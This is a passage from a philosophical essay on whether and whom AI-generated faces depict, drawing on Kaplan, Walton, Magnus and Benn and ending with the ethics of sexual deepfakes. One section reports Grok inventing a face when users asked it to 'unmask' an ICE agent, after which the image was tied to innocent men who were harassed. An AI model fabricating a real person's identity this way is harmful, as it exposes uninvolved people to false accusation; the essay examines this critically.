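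Without an illustrator, the intention that counts might be the program's. *Art in the Time of AI*, an article on whether generated images can be art, insists that the intention behind them must be human, because algorithms had not reached the level of a genuine artificial "mind" when it was written. A system that looks up photographs of a senator and discards drafts that don't resemble her behaves rather like an illustrator who means to draw her. Whether it has intentions in the full sense can be left open here, because its aim comes from the user's request. The question becomes pressing only when a program chooses the person. If a user asks for a famous pop star and a chat program writes a particular singer's name into the prompt it passes on, the program rather than the user has selected her. Conversely, when OpenAI's system turned "Kim Jong-un" into "a political leader", the user meant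 a particular man but the image model received no instruction to show him.

That leaves whoever publishes the image. For pictures in general, Blumson allows the relevant intention to belong to the finder of an object, the curator who exhibits a painting, the writers or producers of a film, or a group whose members do not individually have it. It could well also belong to the person who captions a generated face and posts it.

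Newall describes an imaginary society that treats photographs in much this way. Its photographers take pictures at random and file each one under whatever it looks like. To depict something, they pick a suitable photograph from the file and exhibit it under the thing's name. It then becomes a picture of that thing, even if the camera was pointed at a stain on a wall. Newall thinks no real society would do this, because it would lose the use of photographs as records. But a face invented by a generator isn't a record of anyone, so less would be lost. People who generate a batch of faces, pick one and publish it under a name already behave much like Newall's photographers.

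If the publisher's intention counts, the same file can depict different people in different posts. That is tolerable, since the same drawing of a bearded man might illustrate a life of Moses in one book and a life of Homer in another. But whom a generated image shows may then depend partly on what happens after it leaves the control of the company that runs the generator.

### Shared names and unknown faces

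Intention has a clear advantage when many people share a name, because it determines which of them the user means and the name alone doesn't. But the program receives only the name. Suppose a user types the name of a neighbour, who shares it with a well-known footballer, and the footballer's face appears. Wollheim's rule implies that the image depicts neither of them, because the user did not mean the footballer and nobody can see the neighbour in it.

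Newall discusses a related problem that Lopes raised. An artist means to portray one person but mistakes another for them, and so makes a picture that viewers can recognise only as the second. Newall replies that the artist's intention partly succeeds, because the artist did intend to depict someone with the second person's features, but wrongly believed those features were the first person's. This reply doesn't apply to the user who got the footballer, because that user had no such features in mind before the image arrived.

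People whose looks nobody recorded create the opposite difficulty. Nobody knows what the biblical Bathsheba looked like, if she existed. Rembrandt probably used his companion Hendrickje Stoffels as the model for his painting of her. Newall says the painting depicts both women, with Bathsheba as the primary subject because her depiction depends on that of the model. Michelangelo based the Libyan Sibyl in the Sistine Chapel on drawings of a man. Newall thinks it absurd to say the fresco depicts him, even though viewers can probably see his build in it. Intention gives sensible answers in these cases. If a user asks for Boudica, the queen who led a revolt against the Romans in Britain, and the result happens to look like an actress, it is still meant to be Boudica.

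Yet the Boudica example fits poorly with the second half of Wollheim's rule. If archaeologists found a reliable portrait of her, the existing pictures would still be pictures of Boudica, and viewers would say that the artists had got her face wrong. So an artist can fulfil the intention to depict her without getting her face right. If that is enough for Boudica, it is hard to say why the image in case B, which shows a stranger's face, isn't an inaccurate picture of the neighbour.

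Terrone, in *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction*, separates four things that a standard of correctness can settle: what kind of thing a picture shows, which individual it shows, the place and time from which viewers are to see the scene, and which visible features really belong to the subject. His distinction between kind and individual helps somewhat with case B. Viewers can usually recognize the kind without help, but they often need someone to tell them who the individual is. Many pictures don't need a standard for individuals. For example, a viewer can understand Renoir's painting of a crowd dancing at the Moulin de la Galette in Paris without knowing who the dancers were. The invented dentist of case C is like one of those dancers, except that there was never anyone to identify. The image in case B gets the kind right, since it shows a believable human being, and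 the user's intention could settle which individual it shows.

*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a study of Midjourney, points out that developers train these models to produce an image even when a prompt contains terms the model doesn't recognise. The model may then produce "default images", which closely resemble one another across many unrelated prompts. Two users who name two different neighbours could therefore receive nearly identical pictures of a woman. If intention alone determined whom an image shows, each picture would show the neighbour its user named. Most users would probably say "that isn't her". They might say that a bad painting looks nothing like her, but its painter, unlike the model, would at least have looked at her.

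### An invented face in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in bystanders' videos. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "unmask" him. Within hours an image of a bare-faced man was circulating, along with a name. It was not immediately clear where the name came from. At least two men unconnected with the shooting had that name, and by the next morning strangers were venting their anger at both.

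Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, a report for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found several versions of the image. The man was smiling in one and had both hands on his phone in another. One of the two accused men, a shop owner in another state who had never been to Minnesota, resembled the invented face, though he pointed out to a local newspaper that he had very long hair. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

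The users who asked for the mask to be removed all meant the same man. They did not know his name or face, but they could single him out as the person behind the mask, so their intention was not vague. The agent's gear also came from footage of him. Only the face was invented, so by Wollheim's rule the intention failed there. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Watch out for AI fakes and misinformation* repeated a Washington Post reporter's warning that the tools had no information about what the agent looked like and were guessing. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details", so that an image can be clear but useless for identifying anyone.

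Most people who posted the image with the name presumably also meant the agent, and believed the name was his. A false belief like this doesn't necessarily change whom a person means. Someone at a party who says "the man drinking a martini is my brother" is talking about his brother even if the glass contains a daiquiri. So if intention decides whom an image depicts, this one never depicted the shop owner, however much it looked like him. That seems correct, although it would have done little to help him with the people who were writing to him.

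They made the mistake that Pierini predicts, treating a face that a program had made up at somebody's request as if a camera had recorded it. Medical researchers have made the same mistake with a painting. Newall reports that they examined the left breast of Rembrandt's Bathsheba and diagnosed Stoffels with cancer, tuberculosis or an infection related to breastfeeding. He objects that they read the painting as they would a photograph, although a painting does not reliably record what the painter did not mean to show.

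Real photographs with false captions also spread after the shooting. FOX 21's *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online* describes an image of a man with a Nazi tattoo on his neck, which people shared as a picture of the officer. It came from a video posted two days before the shooting and showed a different man. Briceño (2026), in *This isn’t a photo of Renee Nicole Good*, traced a supposed photograph of the victim to a university department's Facebook page, where it showed another woman. The people who wrote the captions may have meant the officer and the victim as sincerely as Grok's users meant the agent, but each photograph still showed whoever had been in front of the camera. Fact-checkers could correct the captions by finding where the pictures came from, but no such search could have found an owner for the face in Grok's image, because Grok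 invented it.

In this episode, the users' intention was still the most useful guide for a company deciding what to refuse. Comparing the finished face with photographs of real people might have pointed to the shop owner, whom the users had not asked for. A filter that checked only for names would have missed a request to remove a mask. But anyone who read the request beside the uploaded frame could tell that the user wanted a particular living man's face, and that the program had no way to determine what it looked like.

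## The view that an image shows whoever it came from

The photograph of the man with the neck tattoo showed him, and not the ICE officer, because he had stood in front of the camera. Perhaps generated images work the same way, and a generated face shows the person it came from. Who that is would not depend on what the user had in mind or on which faces viewers know. This view would also cover the singer in case D and the woman in case F, whom the intentional standard leaves out.

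Kaplan (1968), in *Quantifying In*, stated the view in a paper that is mostly about belief. He wanted to know what it takes to believe something about a particular person, and he turned to pictures because the distinction he needed is easier to see there than with names. A picture's descriptive content is whatever makes it resemble this or that person. Its genetic character is the chain of events that led to its production. Whom a picture is *of*, in Kaplan's sense, depends entirely on the chain. The person must

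1. play a significant part in the causal chain that produced the picture, and
2. serve as the object for the picture.

Without the second condition, all of an artist's paintings would be of the artist. Kaplan offers the two conditions as a rough guide rather than a definition, and he says little about what serving as the object involves. For a portrait, it presumably means sitting for the painter, and for a photograph, being where the camera points. It is much less clear what it would mean for a generated face, and most of the problems with applying his view to image generators come from this uncertainty.

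On this view, resembling a person is neither necessary nor sufficient for an image to be of them. Kaplan too mentions twins, whose portraits may be indistinguishable and still be of different people. He also reports that one recent photograph of him resembled the comedian Steve Allen and another resembled "nothing on earth", though both were of him. If Kaplan drew his idea of how the typical man will look in a million years, and a man alive today happened to have that face, the drawing would not be of that man unless the man had modelled for it.

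The chain from a person to an image of them can be long, and much of the likeness can be lost. A police artist's drawing from witnesses' descriptions, like the wanted poster, is of the criminal even when it no longer resembles him. Kaplan also imagines a photograph of Julius Caesar that someone photocopies and televises to a monastery, where a monk copies it by hand, and the copying continues through the ages. He would call the last copy a picture of Caesar, however distorted it is and whoever it looks like. By the same reasoning, Grok's "unmasked" image was a picture of the ICE agent with an invented face, not a picture of the shop owner, because it was made from bystanders' footage of the agent and was supposed to show him.

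Kaplan considers an artist who builds a face from features whose frequency in the population is known, and who correctly judges that the result will resemble someone. He says the face is a picture of nobody, because the person it resembles has "no special causal efficacy" in producing it. The same seems true of the generated dentist in case C.

Kaplan later relaxed the corresponding requirement for thought and speech. According to *Kaplan*, a set of lecture notes by S. Marc Cohen (2008), Kaplan came to hold that a speaker can assert something of the first child to be born in the twenty-first century just by describing the child that way. This doesn't obviously help with pictures, because nobody can photograph a child who doesn't exist yet.

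### Seeing Lincoln through a photograph

Kendall Walton made a stronger claim about photographs in his 1984 essay "Transparent Pictures". He argued that someone who looks at a photograph of Abraham Lincoln literally sees Lincoln. He called photographs transparent and said paintings aren't. Magnus (2023) explains the reasoning in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*. Seeing a thing partly consists of having visual experiences that the thing causes purely mechanically. A thing also causes its photograph mechanically, but it causes a painting only through an artist, who looks, forms beliefs and paints accordingly.

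Walton later conceded that "mechanical" was far from clear, and put the point in terms of what would have happened if things had been different. Write $f$ for how a sitter's face looks, $b$ for what the picture-maker believes about it and $I$ for the image. With the lighting, the lens and everything else held constant,

$$I_{\text{photo}} = P(f), \qquad I_{\text{painting}} = Q(b),$$

where $b$ usually depends on $f$ in its turn. If the face changes and the beliefs stay the same, the photograph changes and the painting doesn't. A painter who never noticed the sitter's scar will leave it out, whereas a camera records it whether or not the photographer noticed. The dependence also survives copying. In the 1890s *McClure's Magazine* printed a halftone reproduction of a photograph of a daguerreotype of the young Lincoln, and if anyone can see Lincoln in the daguerreotype, then Magnus thinks they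 can see him in the magazine, or in a digital scan of it.

*On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* (Cohen and Meskin, 2004) notes that Walton's proposal has not convinced many philosophers. One objection is that people who see a coffee cup can tell where it is in relation to themselves, but people who look at a photograph of Lincoln can't tell where he is. Edwin Martin raised a different objection, which Walton takes up in *Looking Again through Photographs*. Feet cause footprints, and earthquakes cause the traces on a seismograph, just as mechanically as faces cause photographs, yet nobody sees an earthquake through the trace, so mechanical causation can't be all there is to seeing. Walton had already said that mechanical causation was only part of seeing.

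But something weaker than transparency might be enough to work out who is in an image. If an image depends on one person's face in this belief-free way, it is connected to that person whether or not viewers literally "see" them. That connection doesn't determine everything the image depicts. In *Pictures, Titles, Depictive Content*, Walton says that both the objects in front of the camera and a title can contribute to what a photograph depicts. A still from a film about Lincoln came from an actor, and audiences are right to see Lincoln in it. Similarly, a generated image with an actress's face and the title "Boudica" might be an image of the actress that depicts Boudica.

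### Lincoln in a funny hat

Magnus asked a version of Stable Diffusion for "Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat; portrait; historically accurate". The hat came out poorly, but the face was recognisably Lincoln's. Magnus argues, against his own inclinations, that this image has the feature that distinguishes photographs from paintings.

Magnus's own beliefs about Lincoln made no difference to the face, because he typed a prompt and the program did the rest. He accepts that people's beliefs affect an image when they generate several, choose one and refine it, as they may usually do, but his image was the first result. The engineers' beliefs about Lincoln made no difference either, because the beliefs they relied on in building the program were about algorithms, data and computing resources.

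Magnus next asks whether the image depends on how Lincoln looked. Nobody could match its pixels to points on Lincoln's face, but if Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the nose in the image would probably be different, because the training data include photographs that show his nose. A photograph of a photograph keeps the mechanical quality of the original, so an image from a program that learned from photographs should keep it too. The training data no doubt also include paintings of Lincoln, so some human judgement shapes the image. But someone could train a generator on photographs alone, and Magnus finds it just as odd to say that looking at its output is like looking at a photograph.

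He thinks the conclusion is wrong, and that only one of the replies he considers defeats it. That reply depends on a neglected passage in which Walton imagines a machine that takes in light and prints a description of the scene. Reading the printout is obviously not seeing the scene, even though the description doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Walton explains this by saying that reading and seeing invite different mistakes. A reader may confuse a house with a horse or a hearse, because the words are alike. Someone looking at the house, or at a picture of it, is more likely to mistake it for a barn.

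An image generator is roughly that machine in reverse. It takes in text and produces a picture, so it can make mistakes about words. Magnus gives the example of a request for an orange colour scheme that produces fruit. He also repeated his Lincoln prompt with the name spelled "Ehbruham Lynkon", and got a much more conspicuous hat on a man who did not look particularly like Lincoln. He had already tried misspelling a name in Midjourney for a blog post, *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx*. The correct spelling reliably produced pictures that looked like Marx, but "karl marks" produced a scruffy man in glasses, some ointment in a jar, a view of a street and a bird sitting on a door handle. A camera pointed at Marx could not make this kind of mistake. Magnus concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs because they allow verbal confusions as well as visual ones.

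The misspelling may not matter for long, because a chat program that rewrites prompts can correct it before the image model receives the prompt. A shared name is a better example of a mistake about words, because correcting the spelling won't stop a generator from showing a footballer's face when someone asks for a neighbour with the same name.

But the argument shows only that part of the route from Lincoln to the image runs through his name. The route could still start with Lincoln. A police artist's picture also depends on words, and the artist may mishear a witness who says "scar", yet Kaplan counts the picture as being of the criminal. So the image can be of Lincoln even if Magnus is right that viewers don't see Lincoln through it. The argument also has little force against case E, where the user supplies the face as a photograph and uses words only to ask for a beach.

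### The route through names

Kaplan credited the philosopher Saul Kripke with showing him that names work much as the copies of Caesar do. In Kripke's account, someone first gives a person a name, perhaps at a baptism, and it then passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. A speaker at the far end of the chain can use "Feynman" to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman without being able to tell him from any other physicist. The speaker need only have picked up the name intending to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain.

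Koch (2025), in *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, argues that the names in a language model's output refer to people in this way, even if the model has no intentions. He thinks that Kripke required an intention only to guarantee continuity between earlier and later uses of a name. Something has to secure that continuity when a speaker picks up the name, and after that it is enough that the speaker doesn't decide to use the name differently. A language model's design secures it as an intention does in people, because developers build the model to keep using words as its training texts use them, and the model cannot decide to give a name to something else.

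Two philosophers have attacked this argument, though both agree with Koch that the names refer. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words "in just the same way" as the writers of the texts do. Models learn from statistics about which words occur together, which is apparently not how people learn, and they can't look at a beach ball and call it red, or apologise. Green prefers an idea from J. L. Austin. Someone who utters a Swahili sentence with a feel for its grammar, but no idea what it means, has still produced Swahili words with their usual meanings, whereas dust that settles into the shapes of those words has not. On this view, language models are sensitive to grammar, so their words, including names, carry their ordinary meanings.

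In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that his claim was about what developers build the models to do, not that models and people work alike inside. He adds that a person who could neither see nor apologise could still refer to Obama. He also thinks that Green makes reference too easy. If Koch utters a random name, "Buguhajorishka", and somebody happens to have it, his grammar is fine, but he has not referred to that person because nothing connects them, just as nothing connects a coincidental likeness to the person it resembles.

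Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, raises a more basic objection that Koch's reply to Green does not address. He argues that training texts give a model only data about sequences of words. Someone could count how often "and" occurs in Wheeler's philosophy books without caring what Kant meant, and he thinks training is like that, so no chain of communication passes through it. He thinks names in the output refer instead because designers built the system to give true answers. A thermostat's temperature display is true on the same basis, although the thermostat means nothing by it.

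Part of Wheeler's evidence is that ChatGPT's answers matched his account of how it works. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT described those answers as a summary of published material. His comparison with counting also seems unfair. The number of "and"s in a book reveals nothing about Kant, but the words that surround "Obama" across the internet are there largely because of what Obama did. Wheeler accepts that an accidental duplicate of a language model would state no truths, so he also thinks the history matters, but he denies that it is a chain of the kind Kripke described.

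The dispute applies directly to one sort of image request, in which a language model supplies the name. When a user asks for a pop star and a chat program adds a particular singer's name to the request, all three philosophers would say that the name refers to her, though no person meant her. Usually a person types the name, and it refers in the ordinary human way.

The claim that the *picture* inherits its reference from the name goes a step further, and it is an inference, because the dispute is about words, not faces. The argument for it parallels Koch's. People captioned photographs of a politician with his name, and the developers trained the generator to produce the kind of picture that goes with a given caption, so when it produces that face in response to the name, it continues the captioners' practice. If the inference is sound, the face and the name both lead back to the same man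 in case A, but only the name leads to the neighbour in case B. Kaplan allows a chain to lose the likeness it began with, as the copies of Caesar do, but each copyist could look at the previous copy, and the police artist at least had descriptions. Nothing about the neighbour's looks entered the process, so it seems more accurate to say that the request was about the neighbour but the picture is not of him.

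Koch describes a variant of the causal theory that helps with the neighbour who shares a name with a footballer. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the "dominant causal source" of the information people associate with it. Nearly everything the generator has learned to associate with this name comes from the footballer, so on this view the picture is of the footballer, whomever the user meant. The intentional standard implied that it was a picture of neither man, which is harder to believe when thousands of fans would recognise the face. Green considers the name "Aristotle", shared by the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. If the training data contain plenty about both, he says, the name is ambiguous, and sometimes there is no fact about which man the model's words refer to. The same could be true of a face that mixes features of two famous namesakes.

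### How strong the link is

Magnus's missing nose suggests a way to compare the links through which a real face can get into a generated one. For each link, we can ask how much the image would change if one person looked different and everything else stayed the same. The amount varies enormously, so the links can be ranked, though the ranking rests on argument rather than measurement.

A reference photo is the strongest link. If the colleague in case E had a different nose, the uploaded photograph would show it, and so, very probably, would the figure on the beach. The user has also picked the colleague out, so there is no doubt about who the object is. The result resembles a darkroom composite, which Walton also discussed. As Magnus explains, Walton would say that someone looking at a photograph of Lincoln with a photographed hat pasted on sees Lincoln and sees a hat, but doesn't see Lincoln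 wearing the hat. Similarly, someone might see the colleague in the generated picture without seeing the colleague on a beach. But the link extends only to what the photograph shows. The footage of the masked ICE agent determined his gear but contained no information about his chin for Grok to use.

Someone who trains a model further on one person's photographs has chosen them because that person is in them, so Kaplan's second condition is easy to meet. A different face would also have produced a different model. The link between image and person is a little looser than with a reference photo, because the model generates the image without any particular photograph as input and combines what it learned from that person's photographs with what it learned earlier about other people's faces.

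When a person is famous and the generator has trained on thousands of captioned photographs of them, the face still passes the nose test, but more can interfere with the link between name and face. That link depends on captions, and some are wrong or name only one of several people in the shot. Paintings and cartoons of a politician add their makers' opinions of him. The name has to be spelled recognisably, and other people may share it. If an automatic caption leaves the name out, the generator may still learn something about the face from the photograph without connecting it to the name. Someone could then appear in an image without being asked for, as the singer does in case D.

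The last case is a single uncaptioned photograph among billions. The woman in it plays some part in the causal chain behind every face the model produces. But if her nose had been different, the dentist in case C would look the same to any human eye, and neither the user nor the developer singled her out. If so slight a part were enough, every generated face would depict everyone in the training data. Kaplan's word "significant" rules out so slight a part but doesn't set a threshold. Evans's "dominant" source doesn't help here, because the largest of a billion tiny contributions is still tiny.

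Memorisation upsets the order, since a single photograph can then decide almost every detail. In case F, the original photographer pointed a camera at the woman and every later stage copied the result, so the output is close to a photocopy. Changing her face would change the picture completely, which makes the link about as strong as with a reference photo. On the causal view, then, the kind of route is only a rough guide, and the test has to be applied to the particular image. The result can be of the woman even if nobody singled her out, just as a camera that goes off by accident still takes a picture of whoever is in front of it.

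### Faces made from many faces

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, made blends deliberately. In the late 1870s he photographed portraits of several people onto one plate, with the eyes lined up and each portrait getting a fraction of the full exposure. He hoped that the composite would bring out what was typical of a group, such as men convicted of violent crimes. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the aligned portraits, the plate records roughly their average,

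$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i,$$

so a change of size $d$ in one man's portrait changes the composite by $d/n$. With two sitters that is half the original difference, and with twenty it is a twentieth, which may be too little to see.

Kaplan says that a picture can be of more than one person, and gives the example of a split-mirror photograph with one man's head on another man's body. In Galton's composites, every man contributes to every part of the picture, and the resulting face usually belongs to none of them. But Kaplan doesn't require resemblance, and Galton chose each portrait and exposed it on the plate, so on Kaplan's conditions a composite of a few men is most naturally a picture of all of them, although none might recognise himself. As the number of men grows, each man's part becomes harder to call significant, and at some point the composite becomes a picture of a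 type. Kaplan's account doesn't determine where that point is.

This is close to the case of an artist who assembles a face from statistical frequencies. Kaplan says that the artist's picture is of nobody, even though the people behind the statistics all contributed to them. It seems that a picture blended from enough particular faces should also be of nobody, and that this includes the picture of the invented dentist.

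A generated face differs from a Galton composite, though. Galton's plates were soft, with ghostly edges where the portraits differed, so anyone could see that they were blends. A generator produces one definite face, with details such as moles or a crooked tooth, and viewers naturally take it to be some individual's, though its origins may be as scattered as those of any composite. The mixture can also be uneven. A face that derives almost entirely from three people, with a trace from a million others, would be of the three if it were of anyone. Finding out how a particular face was mixed would require tracing it back to the training data, because the proportions can't be seen in the face itself.

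In her 2023 essay "Mean Images", the artist Hito Steyerl describes asking Stable Diffusion for a picture of herself and getting an unflattering face. She connects such pictures with Galton's composites and plays on two senses of "mean", average and unkind. She thinks the image shows how she looks when filtered through the averaged contents of the internet, which is a fact about society as much as about her.

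Kaplan's view suggests that the picture is still of her, provided that photographs with her name on them helped to form the face. The prompt used her name, and other people's faces filled in what those photographs did not supply, much as the monk's guess filled in what a smudge hid on Caesar's cheek. "A bad photograph of one is yet a photograph of one", Kaplan wrote, and the same could hold for a bad generated portrait. If the generator had learned nothing from her photographs and had built the face from what it associates with women artists or German surnames, she would be in the same position as the neighbour in case B.

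## The views that it shows nobody, or shows people in more than one sense

Resemblance, intention and causal origin each have odd implications for at least one generated face. One response is to deny that generated images depict anybody. On this view, Steyerl's unflattering portrait would not be a picture of her, so it could not be a bad picture of her.

Masotti calls this position depictive eliminativism. Its appeal is that it makes the awkward cases easy. If the image in case D depicts no one, nobody has to explain how it could depict a singer whom no person meant. But Masotti thinks the position has counterintuitive implications, including for our ethical practices, and it is easy to think of one. A woman finds a generated sexual picture with her face and asks the website to remove it because it is a picture of her. The company behind the generator bans sexual images of real people. If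 eliminativism is true, she is wrong that the picture is of her, and the ban covers nothing that the generator could produce.

An eliminativist can reply that the person complaining only needs to reword her complaint. "It looks like me" and "you made it from my photograph" can both be true of a picture that depicts nobody, and either may be reason enough to take it down. This reply preserves many complaints, but the eliminativist view also undermines a common defence of satire. People tolerate a cruel generated cartoon of a minister asleep at a summit because it is a comment on the minister. If the cartoon depicts nobody, only a caption can make it a comment on anyone.

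Taken literally, eliminativism also implies that a generated picture of a horse doesn't depict a horse. A user who asked for a horse and got a cow couldn't complain that the program had drawn the wrong animal. A milder version uses Terrone's distinction between kinds and individuals to hold that generated images have a standard of correctness for the kind of thing they show, but never for the individual. The picture in case C would then show a dentist but no particular dentist, which is what most people would say anyway. But this version still implies that the edited photograph in case E doesn't show the colleague.

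It is also unclear which images count as synthetic. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, points out that photographers were combining several negatives into one picture in the nineteenth century, and that Victorian portrait studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists. Phone apps now apply a filter before the user takes the picture, so there is no unaltered original. Benn uses this history to argue that altered photographs are still of the people in them, but the history is also a problem for the eliminativist. A studio portrait with a slimmer waist surely depicts the sitter. If an image generated from noise depicts nobody, the change must come somewhere between the two, and case E lies in the middle. This vague boundary makes it hard to apply a blanket claim that synthetic images depict nobody, though it doesn't show that there is no difference between the two ends.

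Magnus suggested something similar to the milder version at the end of his 2022 post about Karl Marx. He proposed that a photograph is *of* Marx and a painted portrait is *about* Marx, whereas the Midjourney image merely resembles him and "evokes him without invoking him", though he wasn't sure he was happy with this. The suggestion has an advantage over eliminativism because evoking someone is still a relation to that person, and a face that makes everyone think of a singer can embarrass her even if it doesn't depict her. But Magnus says that a painting is about Marx because the painter intends it to be, and a user who types Marx's name has the same intention.

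### Benn's two ways of being "of us"

Benn allows more ways for an image to be of someone, not fewer. She wants to know what complaint a person has against the making of a sexual deepfake, as opposed to its effects on viewers or on women in general. Her argument has four premises:

1. Making a sexual image of someone requires that person's consent, and consent to a sexual act is not consent to an image of it.
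2. An image can be of a person in two ways. It can look like them, so that they are identifiable, or they can have a material connection to it, as a sitter has to a photograph.
3. Both connections can survive when someone alters the photograph.
4. Added content or a new context can turn a non-sexual image into pornography, and this too requires the person's consent.

She concludes that making a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent wrongs them, even if nobody else ever sees it. Since children cannot consent, making a sexual deepfake of a child always wrongs the child.

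Guests secretly filmed in holiday flats illustrate the first premise, since they consented to sex but not to the recording. For the fourth, Benn borrows the philosopher Michael Rea's observation that the same nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe would be pornography in *Hustler* but wasn't in *Life*. If publishing a picture in a different magazine can make it pornographic, then pasting a face onto sexual footage can also make a picture pornographic.

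The material connection in the second premise doesn't require a likeness. A photograph taken from the neck down, in silhouette, or so badly that you can't recognise yourself is still a photograph of you. Benn quotes Susan Sontag's remark that people would probably prefer a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare to another fine portrait by Holbein. They would value the photograph for its contact with Shakespeare, since they could learn little about his face from it.

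Benn's conclusion reads as though either connection were enough to require consent, but her argument treats the two unequally. She holds that a material connection can be enough by itself. Likeness by itself may not be, and her example is Putnam's ant, whose track looks like Churchill without depicting him. She says that being identifiable in a deepfake matters because the deepfake derives from photographs of the person. Write $L$ for "the image looks like the person" and $M$ for "the person has a material connection to it". If $M$ is enough alone, and $L$ counts only together with $M$, then consent is required when

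$$(L \land M) \lor M,$$

which is logically equivalent to $M$. Likeness then makes no difference to whether a person has a claim. It can still affect how strong the claim is, and Benn does say that the claim grows stronger the more the image resembles the person.

This would leave out a user who describes a woman's face in such detail that the generator reproduces it without having learned from any photograph of her. Benn says that her argument can explain what is wrong with such an image if its maker intends the woman to be identifiable. In a note, however, she leaves open whether an intentional connection is enough without a photograph. If it is, and $I$ stands for the maker's intention to show the person, the condition becomes

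$$(L \land I) \lor M.$$

This seems the best version of her view. It covers a sexual picture of a named politician and a sexual edit of a colleague's photograph, but not the accidental double in case C.

Perhaps it should not leave the double out. If the invented dentist appeared in pornography, the living dentist who looks the same would object as strongly as anyone. Benn discusses a similar case, in which one identical twin makes pornography and the other complains that people will think it is her. Benn finds force in the complaint, but also in the first twin's answer that her sister was never in front of the camera. That answer has weight partly because the first twin is entitled to use her own face. Nobody has a similar claim to the generated face, so there is less to weigh against the living dentist's complaint than against the second twin's. The dentist's complaint is stronger still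 if the user learns of the resemblance and keeps the picture online.

### Bodies, handprints and pixels

A face swap involves at least two people. In the videos that made deepfakes notorious in 2017, a Reddit user put the faces of film stars on the bodies of pornographic performers. Benn argues mainly on behalf of the person whose face is added to sexual footage. But her example of a neck-down photograph gives the performer the same kind of claim, since the performer's body is still shown after the face is replaced. Consent to making the original film does not cover the use of the performer's body with someone else's face.

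Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, note that neither the actresses whose faces were used nor the performers whose bodies were used consented. They describe the resulting figure as a sum of parts from two women, with apparent intentions that belong to neither. Such a video can therefore be of two real women and yet show a character who is neither of them. When a generator invents the body, there may be no performer, and only the person whose face is used has a material connection to the result.

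Benn considers two objections to treating a material connection as enough by itself. First, the photographer is as much a cause of a photograph as the sitter, but the picture isn't of the photographer. Second, if a stranger left a smeared handprint in the wet paint on your fence and you worked the handprint into a pornographic image, it would be odd to say you needed the stranger's consent.

We can answer the first objection by asking how the picture would change if a person looked different, because a photographer with a different nose would have taken the same photograph. This doesn't answer the second objection, since a different hand would have left a different print. Benn replies that the stranger might well object to some uses of the print, for instance if a racist terrorist organisation adopted it as its symbol. This is plausible, but it suggests that people can object to how others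 use traces of them even when the result isn't a picture of them.

The same distinction helps with training data. Benn doubts that using one pixel of your photograph for the skin colour in a sexual image would require your consent, but she doesn't say how many changes it takes to break the connection between a photograph and an image made from it. She notes that if the connection never breaks, everyone whose photographs helped to train a generator could object to any pornography it makes. They might have good grounds to object, but their complaint would be that a company used their pictures for this purpose, not that every image depicts them.

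Many of those people uploaded their photographs to websites whose terms allowed further use. Benn answers that hardly anyone reads such terms or could refuse them, and that nobody can give open-ended consent to sexual images in advance.

### Authority, sex and power

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, thinks the wrong in a deepfake is that it takes away a person's authority over their image. He says people have a right against "algorithmic conscription", the use of their face or voice as raw material for performances they never gave. He begins with a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman, in which a man makes a sexual deepfake of a woman from pictures she put online, and neither she nor anyone else can ever find out. The deepfake deceives nobody and has no consequences for her, but Kirkpatrick thinks it wrongs her. He concedes that some people don't share this intuition and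 that the disagreement ends in stalemate.

In Kirkpatrick's second case, someone films a body double re-enacting a scene from an actor's pornographic film and adds the actor's face, so that the result matches the original frame by frame. The fake shows nothing false about what the actor has done, and nothing that isn't already public. Kirkpatrick compares its maker to a creditor who is owed £50 and forges the debtor's signature on a cheque for exactly that amount. The sum is right, but only the debtor had the authority to sign. Labelling the video as fake would not make it acceptable, any more than admitting to the forgery would.

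Kirkpatrick doesn't want to forbid every unapproved use of a face. He would allow a customer to show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, or a hobbyist to paint a celebrity from a photograph. He says painters and cartoonists depict a subject by using their own skill to interpret it, whereas an algorithm simulates the subject by processing its features. A simulation is still a picture of someone in the ordinary sense, so the contrast is between two ways of making pictures. It resembles Walton's contrast between paintings, which depend on the maker's beliefs, and photographs, which don't.

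The contrast combines two features that can occur separately. A generator can turn photographs of a politician into a crude cartoon that uses his features as raw material but that nobody would mistake for a performance by him. If a hand-drawn caricature respects his authority, it is hard to see why the generated one doesn't. And a very realistic painting, though made by hand, can make someone appear to do something they never did. The Prindle Institute's *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions* compares an explicit fake with a nude painting of the same person and observes that both may violate the subject's consent and could become public. If the painting wrongs her too, the use of an algorithm can't fully explain the wrong.

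Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that consent can't be the whole explanation either, adapting David Benatar's argument about casual sex and rape. Suppose Alex posts a sexual deepfake of Bella and Charlie posts a non-sexual one of Diane. Neither woman consented, but most people think Alex did something worse, so the difference must have to do with sex. If sex is special because it is a private expression of romantic love, Räsänen says, then selling sexual videos of oneself on the subscription site OnlyFans violates that too. If sex is no more special than eating an apple, it is unclear why a fake sexual video of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, should be worse than a fake video of her eating one. He concludes only that people can't consistently accept OnlyFans and also judge sexual deepfakes worse than non-sexual ones. He doesn't defend sexual deepfakes or condemn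 OnlyFans.

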